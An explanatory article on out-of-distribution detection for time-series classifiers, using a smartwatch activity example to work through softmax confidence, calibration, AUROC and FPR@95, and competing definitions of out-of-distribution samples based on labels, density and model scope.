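# Out-of-distribution time series defined by unseen class labels, and why classifiers give them known labels with high confidence

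## How does a time-series classifier turn a recording into a label?

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as the electrical signal of a heart or the acceleration of a wrist. A time-series classifier is a program that learns from recordings people have already labelled, then gives each new recording one label from a fixed list. It does this even when the recording's true label is not on the list, often with high confidence. Researchers call such recordings out-of-distribution (OOD), while recordings from the same source as the training data, with a true label on the list, are in-distribution (ID). The ordinary steps that turn a recording into a label explain much of why classifiers label OOD recordings with high confidence.

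A smartwatch with an accelerometer and a gyroscope can record six numbers at each instant, three for acceleration along three axes and three for rotation about them. *The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018* (Bagnall, Dau and colleagues, 2018) describes BasicMotions, a small public dataset in this format. Four students wore a smartwatch while standing, walking, running and playing badminton, and the watch sampled its sensors ten times a second for ten seconds. A classifier trained only on the walking and running recordings has those two activities as its labels, and standing and badminton are unseen classes.

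### Cutting the stream into windows

The sensors deliver an unbroken stream, and software cuts it into windows of equal length. A window with n channels and T time steps is a table of n × T numbers. For the watch, n is 6 and T is 100, which makes 600 numbers. Each window is one time-series sample and receives one label. In the notation of Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Time-Series Domain*, the classifier is a function

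$$F:\mathbb{R}^{n\times T}\rightarrow \mathcal{Y}=\{1,\dots,C\},$$

where Y is the label set and C the number of known classes. Here C is 2.

Researchers choose the length of the window. Pebrianto (2026), in *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods*, compared eight classifiers on two collections of smartphone recordings, UCI-HAR and KU-HAR. UCI-HAR has nine channels and windows of 128 steps, or 2.56 seconds at 50 measurements a second, and each window overlaps the next by half. Pebrianto cut KU-HAR's six-channel recordings into non-overlapping windows of 300 steps, or three seconds, and discarded any remainder. Short windows can split a movement, and *Signature-Based Feature Learning for Human Activity Recognition* (2026) gives the example of a walking step that begins in one window and ends in the next. A long window may include a change of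 activity, such as the moment when the wearer starts to run, but it still gets a single label.

Software usually puts the channels on a common scale before classification. Pebrianto subtracted each channel's mean and divided by its standard deviation, computing both from the training data alone and applying them unchanged to every later window. The watch would therefore scale a badminton window using means and standard deviations computed only from walking and running.

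### From a window to one number per class

Six hundred raw numbers are hard to classify directly, so the classifier first reduces them to features. An engineer chooses these by hand in older methods. Pebrianto's versions computed 17 summaries per channel, including the mean, the spread and the dominant frequency, which gives 102 features for a six-channel window. A neural network instead learns its features during training. In a convolutional network, a filter is a short pattern of weights that slides along the time axis. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the measurement it lines up with and adds up the products. The sum is large where the signal resembles the pattern. Further layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones. A pooling step then averages each final filter's output over time, leaving one number per filter.

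The residual network that *TS-OOD* (Gungor, Rios and colleagues, 2025) uses for time series follows this plan, with three blocks of three convolutional layers each, then pooling, then the layer that produces the class probabilities. The vector just before the class scores holds the network's features, written h below. Learned features are not always better than handmade ones. In Pebrianto's tests on KU-HAR, which has 18 activities, an ensemble of decision trees using handmade features reached a macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that gives every class equal weight) of 0.857, against 0.828 for the best network, though results varied widely between groups of participants. Research on unseen labels nevertheless deals mostly with networks.

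The last layer turns the features into one raw score per known class. These scores are the logits. For class k, with learned weights w and a learned constant b,

$$z_k = w_k\cdot h + b_k .$$

All of Pebrianto's networks end in this kind of layer, with six outputs for the six activities in UCI-HAR and 18 for the 18 in KU-HAR, while the watch needs two outputs.

In a simplified example, the watch's network produces only two features. The first is large when the arm swings slowly and evenly, and the second is large when hard footfalls jolt the arm. Real features seldom have such clear meanings. The weights are 1.5 and −1.0 for walking and −0.5 and 3.0 for running, and the constants are zero. For a window with features 2.0 and 0.5, the walking logit is 1.5 × 2.0 − 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the running logit is −0.5 × 2.0 + 3.0 × 0.5 = 0.5.

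Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}e^{z_j}} .$$

| Known class | Logit | Exponential of the logit | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.88 |
| Running | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.12 |

The classifier returns the class with the largest probability, which is always the class with the largest logit, so it labels this window walking. It would apply the same arithmetic to a window from a badminton match, and the sum in the denominator would still include only walking and running.

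### What training rewards

The weights come from training. For each labelled window, a loss function measures how badly the probabilities fit the label, and the training program adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the average loss down. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which Gungor and colleagues write for time series as

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{k=1}^{C} y_k\log p_k ,$$

where y is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Only one term survives, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. If the window in the table really is walking, the loss is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13. If it is running, the loss is −ln 0.12, or about 2.13.

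Each adjustment follows the slope of the loss, and for cross-entropy the slope with respect to a logit is $p_k - y_k$. For the walking window, this is −0.12 for the walking logit and +0.12 for the running logit, so a training step raises the first and lowers the second. The adjustment shrinks as the probability of walking nears 1 but never reaches zero. For example, doubling every weight in the last layer would change the logits to 5.0 and 1.0. The label would stay the same, but the probability of walking would rise from 0.88 to 0.98 and the loss would fall from 0.13 to 0.02. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that an image classifier can still reduce the loss by raising its confidence after it classifies nearly all its training samples correctly.

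Every training label comes from the label set. The watch's training data contain windows labelled walking or running, and training lowers the loss on each window by raising the probability of its labelled class. No window is labelled "neither", so no term in the loss favours low confidence for an activity outside the label set.

### Confidence and calibration

Classifiers make mistakes among their known classes too. When Pebrianto tested a decision-tree ensemble on people who were not in the training data, it recognised 55.5% of the running windows in KU-HAR and only 39.8% of the stair-climbing windows. Users therefore want to know how far to trust each label. The usual measure is the confidence, meaning the largest softmax probability, which is 0.88 in the worked example.

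Whether 0.88 deserves to be read as an 88% chance of being right is a matter of calibration. Guo and colleagues explain the idea with 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8: if the classifier is well calibrated, about 80 of them are correct. Formally, with Ŷ for the predicted label and P̂ for its confidence, perfect calibration means

$$P(\hat{Y}=Y\mid \hat{P}=p)=p \quad\text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

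The expected calibration error measures how far a classifier's confidence is from its accuracy. Predictions are sorted into bins by confidence, and the error is the average of each bin's gap between average confidence and accuracy, weighted by the bin's share of the predictions. Suppose the watch labels 100 windows. One bin holds 60 windows with average confidence 0.95, of which 51 (85%) have the right label. Another holds 40 windows with average confidence 0.65, of which 24 (60%) are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

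In *Beyond Output-Space Calibration*, Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026) trained eight types of network on eight public time-series datasets and found an average calibration error of 0.097, and 0.081 on BasicMotions. Of all wrong predictions, 12.8% had confidence above 0.9. Calibration error can be low even when many of the wrong predictions are confident. On Wafer, an industrial dataset, it was only 0.015, yet 45.5% of the wrong predictions had confidence above 0.9. This can happen because calibration error is an average, so a small number of wrong predictions adds little to it, however confident they are.

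Calibration is also limited because it is defined over samples from one distribution, and in the studies above, all of those samples have labels in the label set. A watch that is perfectly calibrated on walking and running could give any confidence to a window recorded during badminton, for which both of its labels are wrong.

### Measuring whether a score separates known from unseen

A system meant to notice unseen activities must not only label each window but also decide whether to accept or flag it. It usually computes an OOD score for the window and flags the window if the score reaches a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest score, which uses only the confidence. This method, called maximum softmax probability (MSP), is still the standard baseline. It treats low confidence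 as a sign of unfamiliar data, so one minus the confidence can serve as the OOD score, which is 0.12 for the window in the table.

One measure of how well an OOD score separates OOD samples from ID samples is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which requires no threshold. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's interpretation, applied to OOD detection, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD sample has a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen ID sample. Suppose four walking or running windows, which are ID, have scores of 0.01, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.30, and three badminton windows, which are OOD, have scores of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.03. The badminton window at 0.40 scores higher than all four ID windows, the one at 0.20 scores higher than three, and the one at 0.03 scores higher than one. The OOD window therefore has the higher score in 8 of the 12 pairs, which gives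 an AUROC of 0.67. Perfect separation gives 1, and an uninformative score gives 0.5 on average.

An AUROC below 0.5 is worse than guessing, because the score tends to rank the two groups the wrong way round. If the badminton scores were instead 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02 (confidences of 0.90, 0.97 and 0.98), only 4 of the 12 pairs would come out right and the AUROC would be 0.33. The classifier would typically be more confident about badminton than about walking and running. *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.39 for MSP on real data, in one group of tests that involved spectrographic series. Reversing the sign of the score would turn 0.33 into 0.67, but whoever built the watch would have to know in advance that the unseen activity gets high confidence, and the next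 unseen activity might not.

A device has to use one threshold, and AUROC does not show how well any single threshold works. Lunardi and colleagues describe the common practice of setting the threshold so that a fixed share of ID samples, say 95%, passes as known. The second standard measure, FPR@95, is the share of OOD samples that also passes that threshold. FPR stands for false positive rate. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) explains that the convention counts ID samples as positives, so an OOD sample that passes is a false positive. Suppose 95 of 100 walking and running windows have confidence of at least 0.65, and the watch uses that value as its threshold. If 28 of 40 badminton windows also reach 0.65, FPR@95 is 28/40, or 0.70. Lower is better, and a score unrelated to the activity would give an FPR@95 of about 0.95.

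The two measures can disagree. In the first set of seven windows above, a threshold low enough to accept all four known windows rejects only one of the three badminton windows, although the AUROC of 0.67 is well above chance. A few known windows with unusually low confidence can cause this, because the threshold must be low enough to accept them too.

### The public archives

Most of the evidence on time-series classifiers comes from two public collections of labelled data. The UCR (University of California, Riverside) archive holds univariate series, which have one channel. It began in 2002 with 16 datasets and reached 128 in 2018. The UEA (University of East Anglia) archive holds multivariate series, which have two or more channels. It opened in 2018 with 30 datasets, including BasicMotions. In March 2026, *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues,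 2026) expanded the UEA archive to 133 datasets and renamed it Multiverse. Much of the published work on unseen labels still uses some or all of the original 30.

Datasets in the archives have a closed list of labels, as the watch does. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) reports the criticism that every item belongs to exactly one well-defined class, with no option for "unknown". Its example is a dataset of the twelve hand signals that a cricket umpire makes. The umpire makes no signal for perhaps 99% of a match, so a practical system would arguably need a thirteenth class for those periods, and its contents would vary enormously.

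Many of the datasets are also small. In *MONSTER*, Dempster, Foumani and colleagues (2025) put the median size at 217 examples for UCR and 255 for UEA, and assembled a repository of much larger datasets in response. The original UEA datasets range from 12 to 30,000 training samples. The expanded archive includes one with 47 million, but 41 of its 133 datasets have 200 or fewer.

Belkhouja and colleagues think detection methods from image recognition fail on time series partly because the samples are small, and a few dozen windows don't represent the known classes well. Small test sets also make the measurements less precise. BasicMotions has 40 test windows across its four activities. If walking and running are the known classes and account for half of the windows, a threshold that accepts 95% of the known windows accepts 19 of the 20, so the reported FPR@95 depends on the confidence of one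 or two windows.

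## When does a time-series sample count as out-of-distribution?

A badminton window is OOD for the watch because badminton is not one of the watch's two labels. Belkhouja and colleagues define OOD samples this way for time series in general. They treat a sample as a pair (x, y), where x is the window and y is its true label, and call the pair OOD if

$$y\notin\mathcal{Y}.$$

The condition depends on the true label and the label set, not on the measurements x or the classifier's weights. To apply it, you need to know what the wearer was doing and which labels the classifier has. The same badminton window would be in-distribution for a classifier trained on all four BasicMotions activities. Two networks with the same labels have the same OOD samples, even if they handle them differently.

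### Variants of the label definition

Lunardi and colleagues state the condition for whole sets of data. Their OOD test set has a label space of its own, which shares no label with the classifier's label set:

$$\mathcal{Y}_{\text{ood}}\cap\mathcal{Y}_{\text{in}}=\emptyset.$$

If the test set's label space is disjoint from the set of known labels Y, every sample in it also satisfies y ∉ Y, so the two definitions give the same result for each window. Disjoint label spaces describe an experiment in which a researcher has one collection of known activities and another of unseen ones. A day's recording from a watch mixes known and unseen activities, so the condition y ∉ Y has to be applied to each window separately.

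*DIVERSIFY* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a framework for learning from time series whose distribution changes over time, lets the test data include unknown classes as well as all C known ones. It merges the unknown classes into a single class, numbered C + 1. For the watch, standing and badminton would both be labelled 3, and a detector that outputs 3 for either would be correct. OOD detection then resembles ordinary classification with one more class, except that the training data contain no examples of that class and its members may have nothing in common. For example, the wrist hardly moves during standing but swings a racket during badminton.

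Despite the name, none of these conditions refers to a probability distribution. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for image classifiers, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) note that even the field's founding papers lack a formal definition of OOD data, and they propose one. They call a distribution OOD relative to a reference distribution if nearly all its samples lie where ID samples practically never occur. Formally, for every δ between 0 and 1, some region of (x, y) pairs must hold more than δ of the OOD distribution's probability and an arbitrarily small share of the reference distribution's.

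Because the region consists of pairs, a new label is enough to make a sample OOD. A window labeled badminton has probability zero under the watch's training distribution even if its 600 numbers exactly match those of a running window. The definition also covers some samples with known labels. Suppose a new model of the watch adds a constant offset to every measurement, and no training window has that offset. Running windows from the new watch lie in a region with no ID probability, so they are OOD if the definition is taken literally. Zhang and colleagues still count altered samples of known classes as in-distribution, because their labels are in the label set. So in practice they use the label definition, which is narrower than their formal one.

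### Semantic and covariate shift

The constant offset is a covariate shift, which changes the inputs but not the classes. A semantic shift introduces new classes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference in terms of probabilities. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(X) differs between training and use, while P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. Under semantic shift, P(Y | X) changes, as when a classifier trained on dogs and cats is shown a fox. For the watch, a new wearer with a short stride is a covariate shift, and a game of badminton is a semantic shift.

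Papers differ in notation and terms. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) write semantic shift as a change in P(Y), the distribution of labels. Read literally, this is too broad, because it includes changes in the proportions of known classes. If the training participants walked for half of the recorded time and a postal worker walks for 95% of it, P(Y) changes but no class is added. Statisticians often call such a change "label shift", but Lu and colleagues use that term for the arrival of new classes.

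Yang and colleagues explain that designers normally expect a classifier to cope with covariate shift, so it should still label a new wearer's run as running. When a sample belongs to a new class, the classifier should make no prediction. They allow exceptions in high-risk work such as medical image classification, where a designer may want the system to reject anything that departs from the training data, whatever its label.

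In time series, the two shifts often occur together. Lunardi and colleagues point out that a change in the activity or process often comes with a change in sensors, recording protocol, population or preprocessing. Signals can also vary when the label stays the same. Lu and colleagues show that walking data differ from person to person, and that electrical recordings of muscle activity drift over time. If a research team records badminton with new players and a different watch, a detector that flags the windows may have reacted to the players or the watch rather than the new activity. Withholding one class from a single dataset avoids this ambiguity because the sensor stays the same, but Lunardi and colleagues object that such tests leave out the changes in recording conditions that occur in practice.

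### The runner who stumbles and the runner who falls

Anomaly detection, an older field than OOD detection, looks for observations that deviate from some idea of what is normal. Belkhouja and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imagined system that recognises running, standing, walking and swimming. If a runner stumbles, the activity is still running, though irregular, so the event is an anomaly. If the runner slips and falls, none of the four labels fits, so the event is OOD.

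The argument relies partly on the claim that anomalies come only from covariate shift, for which they cite Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*. The review does not support this claim, because it also describes "semantic anomalies", such as a dog among cats. Yang and colleagues also include new classes in anomaly detection. By either account, the fall is also an anomaly. The example therefore shows that some anomalies are not OOD, but not that OOD samples and anomalies are separate kinds of event.

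Whether the stumble is OOD depends on the label set. In the fall-detection dataset *SisFall* (Sucerquia, López and Vargas-Bonilla, 2017), volunteers wore a motion sensor at the waist and performed 19 everyday activities and 15 types of fall, each with its own label. The everyday activities include near-falls such as stumbling while walking, as *A Large-Scale Open Motion Dataset (KFall) and Benchmark Algorithms* notes. *On the Heterogeneity of Existing Repositories of Movements*, a comparison of several such datasets, also puts stumbles and trips in a separate category from walking and running. If a classifier were trained on all the SisFall labels except the stumble, a fall would belong to a known class and a stumble would be OOD, the reverse of the result for the imagined runner.

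The signals do not settle the question either, because a trip can lead to a stumble or a fall. Sucerquia and colleagues cite estimates that the critical phase of a fall lasts 300 to 500 milliseconds. If a window ends just after the trip, its measurements may not show whether the runner recovered. The distinction between a stumble and a fall holds for the label set Belkhouja and colleagues chose, as long as annotators count a stumble as part of running.

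### Anomaly detection and open-set recognition

A firmer difference between anomaly detection and OOD detection is the system's task. According to Yang and colleagues, an anomaly detector treats all normal data as one group and does not need to distinguish walking from running. An OOD detector works alongside a classifier, which must still label the known classes accurately. Belkhouja and colleagues write that methods for time-series anomalies assume the normal samples resemble one another, which fails when the normal data include several classes. These methods may also look for a single unusual time step, whereas an OOD sample is a whole window.

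The time of an event can make it anomalous without changing its label. Ruff and colleagues call an observation a contextual anomaly if it is anomalous only in its context, such as a freezing day in the Amazon rainforest. If someone who always runs in the evening goes running at three in the morning, a health monitor might reasonably raise an alert. But the label is still running, and every window may look ordinary, so all the windows are in-distribution under the label definition.

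Open-set recognition closely resembles OOD detection. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) describe its usual form in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. A researcher trains a classifier on K of a dataset's N classes and tests it on all N, and the system must label samples from the K known classes and detect the rest. When K is 1, the task becomes novelty detection. Yang and colleagues conclude that open-set recognition and OOD detection address the same problem in multi-class classification. The two differ mainly by convention, since open-set researchers split one dataset by class, while OOD researchers usually bring in another dataset. Open-set researchers also discourage training on extra data from outside the known classes, which OOD researchers permit.

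In activity recognition, "out-of-distribution" (OOD) and "open set" are interchangeable. *Out-of-Distribution Detection of Human Activity Recognition with Smartwatch Inertial Sensors*, which deals with physiotherapy exercises, presents them as two names for one classification problem. In *Open-Set Recognition of Human Activities from Head-Mounted Inertial Sensor*, Cortese, Solbiati and colleagues (2026) leave one activity at a time out of the known set and test whether the system detects it, which is OOD detection as defined by class labels.

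### Where the label and the signal disagree

The main rival to the label definition uses the measurements alone. Ruff and colleagues start from the distribution of normal data, with probability density p⁺, and define the set of anomalies as

$$\mathcal{A}=\{x : p^{+}(x)\le\tau\}.$$

A window belongs to this set if similar windows are rare among normal data, and the threshold τ sets how rare they must be. Many people understand "out-of-distribution" roughly this way. For the watch, normal data are walking and running windows. A signal can be typical or atypical of these windows, and its label can be known or unseen, so there are four combinations.

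| True label | Signal | Example | By label | By density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: running | Typical | A steady run with the watch worn as in training | ID | ID |
| Known: running | Untypical | A run with the watch sliding on a loose strap | ID | OOD |
| Unseen: elliptical trainer | Typical | A session in which the arms swing as they do in running | OOD | ID |
| Unseen: badminton | Untypical | A rally with several overhead smashes | OOD | OOD |

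The definitions conflict on both the loose strap and the elliptical trainer. Cases like the trainer are realistic. Sucerquia and colleagues chose some of SisFall's everyday activities because their acceleration curves resemble those of falls. A classifier trained on falls but not on those activities would therefore receive signals from unseen classes that resemble its training data. Ruff and colleagues give a similar example from images, where a white cat is closer to a dog, pixel by pixel, than to the other cats.

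For the elliptical trainer, the label definition can require a distinction that no detector can make. Suppose 100 windows are practically identical, 90 from running and 10 from the trainer. Any score computed from the measurements will be about the same for all of them, so a threshold must either accept the 10 unseen windows or reject the 90 known ones. More training data would not help. Only other information could, such as the wearer's location, which changes during a run but not on a trainer.

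Under the density definition, the loose strap triggers an alarm that may or may not be useful. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, show the difficulty by brightening an image classifier's test pictures in steps. Accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original pictures to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. No step marks where the pictures leave the original distribution, and after the first step the classifier is still right four times out of five. Under the label definition, all the pictures remain in-distribution, including those the classifier gets wrong.

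A density threshold also flags some windows when nothing has changed. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, note that an anomaly may come from a sparse part of the training distribution. If the watch's designers set τ so that 5% of walking and running windows fall below it, those windows count as anomalous even though they are ordinary. The result also depends on the training sample. Belkhouja and colleagues observe that athletic and young runners may produce different patterns within the running class. A watch trained only on athletes would flag a child's run as untypical, even though running is a known label.

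In practice, most detectors combine the two definitions because they have access to the signal but not the label. Belkhouja and colleagues, for instance, define out-of-distribution samples by label, but their seasonal ratio method finds them using estimated likelihoods of the signal.

### Difficulties with the true label

A watch in everyday use records the sensor data x but not the label y. In an experiment, the researchers know the true label because they asked the participants to run, or watched them do it. Without such a record, nobody can use the label definition to tell which samples are OOD, even afterwards. Sucerquia and colleagues describe an earlier collection, tFall, for which ten people carried smartphones for a week. The everyday part of the data has no activity labels, so nobody can tell from the collection which of its windows a given classifier should recognise. Belkhouja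 and colleagues note that people can pick out OOD images by eye but find this difficult with time series, so adding the labels later is harder than it would be for photographs.

Even with a complete record of the day, whether a sample is OOD depends on how finely the classes were divided. *On the Heterogeneity of Existing Repositories of Movements* counts running and jogging in the same row of its comparison. Under that convention, a jogging window is in-distribution for a watch classifier trained on running. If the annotators of the training data labeled jogging separately and left it out, the same window is OOD. Similarly, in SisFall, a sideways fall withheld from training is an unseen class if every type of fall has its own label, but a known class if all falls share one. *CAPTURE-24*, which presents a dataset of wrist recordings from daily life, labels activities at several levels of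 detail and notes that the number of possible activities is practically infinite. An OOD result for activities therefore means little unless it is reported with the level of detail used to define the classes.

Mistakes of this kind have affected published tests outside time series. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a collection of scanned documents whose creators never published category definitions. Later researchers used receipts and business cards as OOD documents, but the audit found receipts in the known category "budget" and business cards in "resume". Such tests penalize a detector for correctly accepting a receipt as a budget document.

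A classifier with a label for everything else can still mistake an unfamiliar activity for a known one. *Exploring the Impact of the NULL Class on In-the-Wild Human Activity Recognition* observes that most of what people do in a day is of no importance to an activity recogniser, and designers can collect such movement in a "null" class. If the watch had a third label meaning "neither walking nor running", every activity would fall under one of its labels, so y ∉ Y could never be true. But the null class's training windows can cover only some of the other activities, and the watch might still label an unfamiliar one as running. Under the label definition, that error would be an ordinary misclassification.

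Windows that contain more than one activity cause a different problem, because the definition assumes that each window has one true label. In one SisFall exercise, a participant jogs, trips and falls. If the critical phase of the fall lasts 300 to 500 milliseconds, it fills between a tenth and a sixth of a three-second window, and between 3% and 5% of the watch's ten-second window. Such a window would be labeled jogging if the label goes to the longest activity, but a fall if any fall takes priority. For a classifier trained on jogging but not falling, the window is in-distribution under the first rule and OOD under the second. Overlapping windows create more of these cases. If each window overlaps the next by half, every instant of the fall lies in two windows, which may contain different amounts of jogging.

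Some windows arguably have no label. Sucerquia and colleagues mention that people may leave a phone on a table after a call, interrupting monitoring. Suppose a runner leaves the watch in a locker during a run. If y describes the person, the true label is running and the window is in-distribution, although the watch did not record the run. If y describes the movement of the watch, the label is something like "not worn" and the window is OOD. If the window has no label, the pair (x, y) is incomplete and the definition does not apply. Guérin and colleagues list sensor failure under covariate shift, where the original label stays valid, but they also ask whether a badly corrupted picture of a dog should still count as a dog. Belkhouja and colleagues leave random noise out of their tests because it lacks the characteristics of a time series, and they expect image-recognition methods to detect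 it well. A motionless watch is harder to dismiss as noise because its accelerometer registers a constant acceleration from gravity, much as it might on the wrist of someone standing still.

### Defining OOD by the model's scope

An alternative is to call an input OOD if it is outside the range that the model's designers meant it to handle. Several writers on the label definition describe its purpose in these terms. Lunardi and colleagues refer to samples outside the model's "intended generalization scope", and Yang and colleagues to samples to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs* (2023) defines in-distribution inputs as those the model is intended to handle, and stresses that this set is wider than the training data. For example, a classifier meant for sitting birds should accept them on trees, snow or water,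 even if its training pictures didn't include all of these backgrounds.

This approach has several advantages. The designers of the watch could declare that "running" includes jogging, that the watch must be on the wrist, and that each window should contain a single activity. The jogging window would then be in scope, and the watch in the locker and the window with half a fall would be out of scope. Nobody would have to decide whether a watch in a locker has a true label. The designers could also exclude a run with the watch on the ankle, which counts as in-distribution under the label definition. The definition would also reflect what the user needs to know, which is whether to trust the output at all.

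This definition depends on the statement of scope, though, and scope can mean different things. Safety engineers specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses it to distinguish inputs outside the domain, inputs inside it that the training data don't cover, and failures that arise in building the model. If a company sells the watch to older people for daily wear, falls are a foreseeable part of its use and lie inside the domain. A monitor that checked only for use outside the domain would miss a fall, and a classifier without a label for falls would give it another label. The statement of scope must therefore include the classifier's label set as well as the conditions in which people may use it.

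Guérin and colleagues avoid statements of intent and define scope by results. With Ω(x) as the correct answer for input x, the scope of a classifier f is the set of inputs that it gets right:

$$\mathcal{D}_f=\{x : f(x)=\Omega(x)\}.$$

A sample is "out-of-model-scope" if the classifier labels it wrongly. Samples from unseen classes always are, since the classifier has no correct label for them. An ordinary run is out of scope if the watch labels it walking, and a run recorded with a loose strap is still in scope if the watch labels it running. Guérin and colleagues argue that users care about wrong outputs, whatever their origin, and that researchers with labelled test data can measure these directly without deciding where a distribution ends.

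This is a persuasive standard for judging a safety monitor, but as a definition of OOD it loses the useful distinction between errors on known classes and samples from unseen ones. If a watch confuses walking with running, its designers may need better training data, but for an unseen activity they need a new label or a way for the watch to refuse to classify it. The scope also changes whenever someone retrains the classifier, so two classifiers with the same labels no longer have the same OOD samples. Ω(x) is also as hard to observe in use as y.

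*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) also uses the term "out-of-model-scope", but for inputs that don't produce the meaningful features inside the network that its output depends on. A device can test for this without knowing the true answer. For an activity classifier, a similar check might reject data from a watch in a locker, but it could still accept data from an elliptical trainer session if the arm swing produces the same features as running.

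The label definition is more practical for research on public archives. A collection of labelled windows has no single intended use, so a researcher who defined OOD by scope would have to invent that scope. Withholding a class instead determines which windows count as OOD, apart from the doubts about granularity and mixed windows. Lunardi and colleagues accordingly describe their goal in terms of scope but define their test data by labels.

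## Why does the classifier always return a known label?

When the wearer plays badminton, both of the watch's labels are wrong, yet the watch returns one of them. Better training would not prevent this, because the classifier can only output labels from its label set. Belkhouja and colleagues note that a classifier trained on C classes assigns one of those C labels to an OOD sample too. Lunardi and colleagues define the returned label as the most probable class in the label set, so badminton is not among the classes compared.

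The probabilities cannot indicate "none of these" either. They sum to one, so the largest is at least 1/C, which is 0.5 for the watch. A largest probability of 0.5 cannot reliably be read as "neither", because the watch also gives 0.5 to each activity when a window certainly belongs to one of them but fits both equally well.

Other kinds of classifier have the same restriction. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the k training samples most similar to a new one and uses each class's share of them as that class's probability. Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, points out that these shares also sum to one, which leaves no probability for unknown classes. If the five training windows nearest to a badminton window are all labelled running, the classifier gives running a probability of 1, however distant those windows are.

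### The probability that training leaves out

A user wants P(y = k | x), the probability of activity k given the measurements, with every activity a person might do taken into account. The classifier estimates something narrower, as Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) show in *Generalized ODIN* using the rule of conditional probability. With Y as the label set, the two are related by

$$P(y=k\mid x)=P(y=k\mid x,\;y\in\mathcal{Y})\times P(y\in\mathcal{Y}\mid x).$$

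The probability that a sample belongs to known class k is the product of two factors. The first is the probability of class k if the true label is a known one, and the second is the probability that the true label is a known one. In Hsu and colleagues' example, an unfamiliar sample has a probability of 0.1 of belonging to one of the known classes and 0.09 of belonging to the most likely one. A classifier's output is calculated as if the label were known, so the most likely class gets a probability of 0.09/0.1, or 0.9.

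Cross-entropy training moves the classifier's output toward the first factor. Suppose that among training windows with measurements x, a share $q_k$ has label k. The slope of the loss for one window is $p_k-y_k$, so its average over these windows is $p_k-q_k$. The adjustments cancel out when $p_k=q_k$. Every training window has a known label, so $q_k$ estimates the probability of class k given both x and a known label. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training would reproduce the first factor exactly, but the confidence in Hsu and colleagues' example would still be 0.9.

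More training data can make unseen classes harder to detect. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on images of airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a method that also represents uncertainty about the network's weights. Some researchers hope to use this uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs. As the training set grew, the uncertainty shrank and OOD detection got worse.

The second factor depends on data that the classifier never receives. Let π be the share of samples in use that come from unseen classes. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the densities of known and unseen samples, which measure how common values near x are in each group. Bayes' rule gives

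$$P(y\in\mathcal{Y}\mid x)=\frac{(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)}{(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)+\pi\,p_{\text{out}}(x)} .$$

Training windows carry information about $p_{\text{in}}$ but none about π or $p_{\text{out}}$. Hsu and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to learn this factor without OOD data, so designers have to add assumptions.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that detection depends on those assumptions. No method trained only on known samples can separate them from unseen ones in general, even if the two groups never overlap, because any finite training set is compatible with infinitely many pairs of known and unseen distributions. Detection becomes learnable if unseen samples always lie more than some fixed distance from known ones, although the number of training samples needed may have no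 fixed limit. An elliptical-trainer session that produces the same signal as a run violates the distance assumption.

Even a correct second factor would leave the label unchanged, because it multiplies all C probabilities by the same number and so doesn't change which is largest. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) describes the same property in a related method, which lowers the confidence for unfamiliar inputs but keeps the ranking of the classes. A system needs an additional rule to withhold a label.

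### A perfect classifier that is almost certainly wrong

Suppose the watch's network produces a single feature, x, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1 in each activity. The mean is 0 for walking and 4 for running, and the two activities are equally common in training. The exact probability of running, given that the label is known, is then

$$P(\text{running}\mid x,\;y\in\mathcal{Y})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(4x-8)}} .$$

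A softmax with logits 0 for walking and 4x − 8 for running computes this exactly, so training on more walking and running windows cannot improve the classifier.

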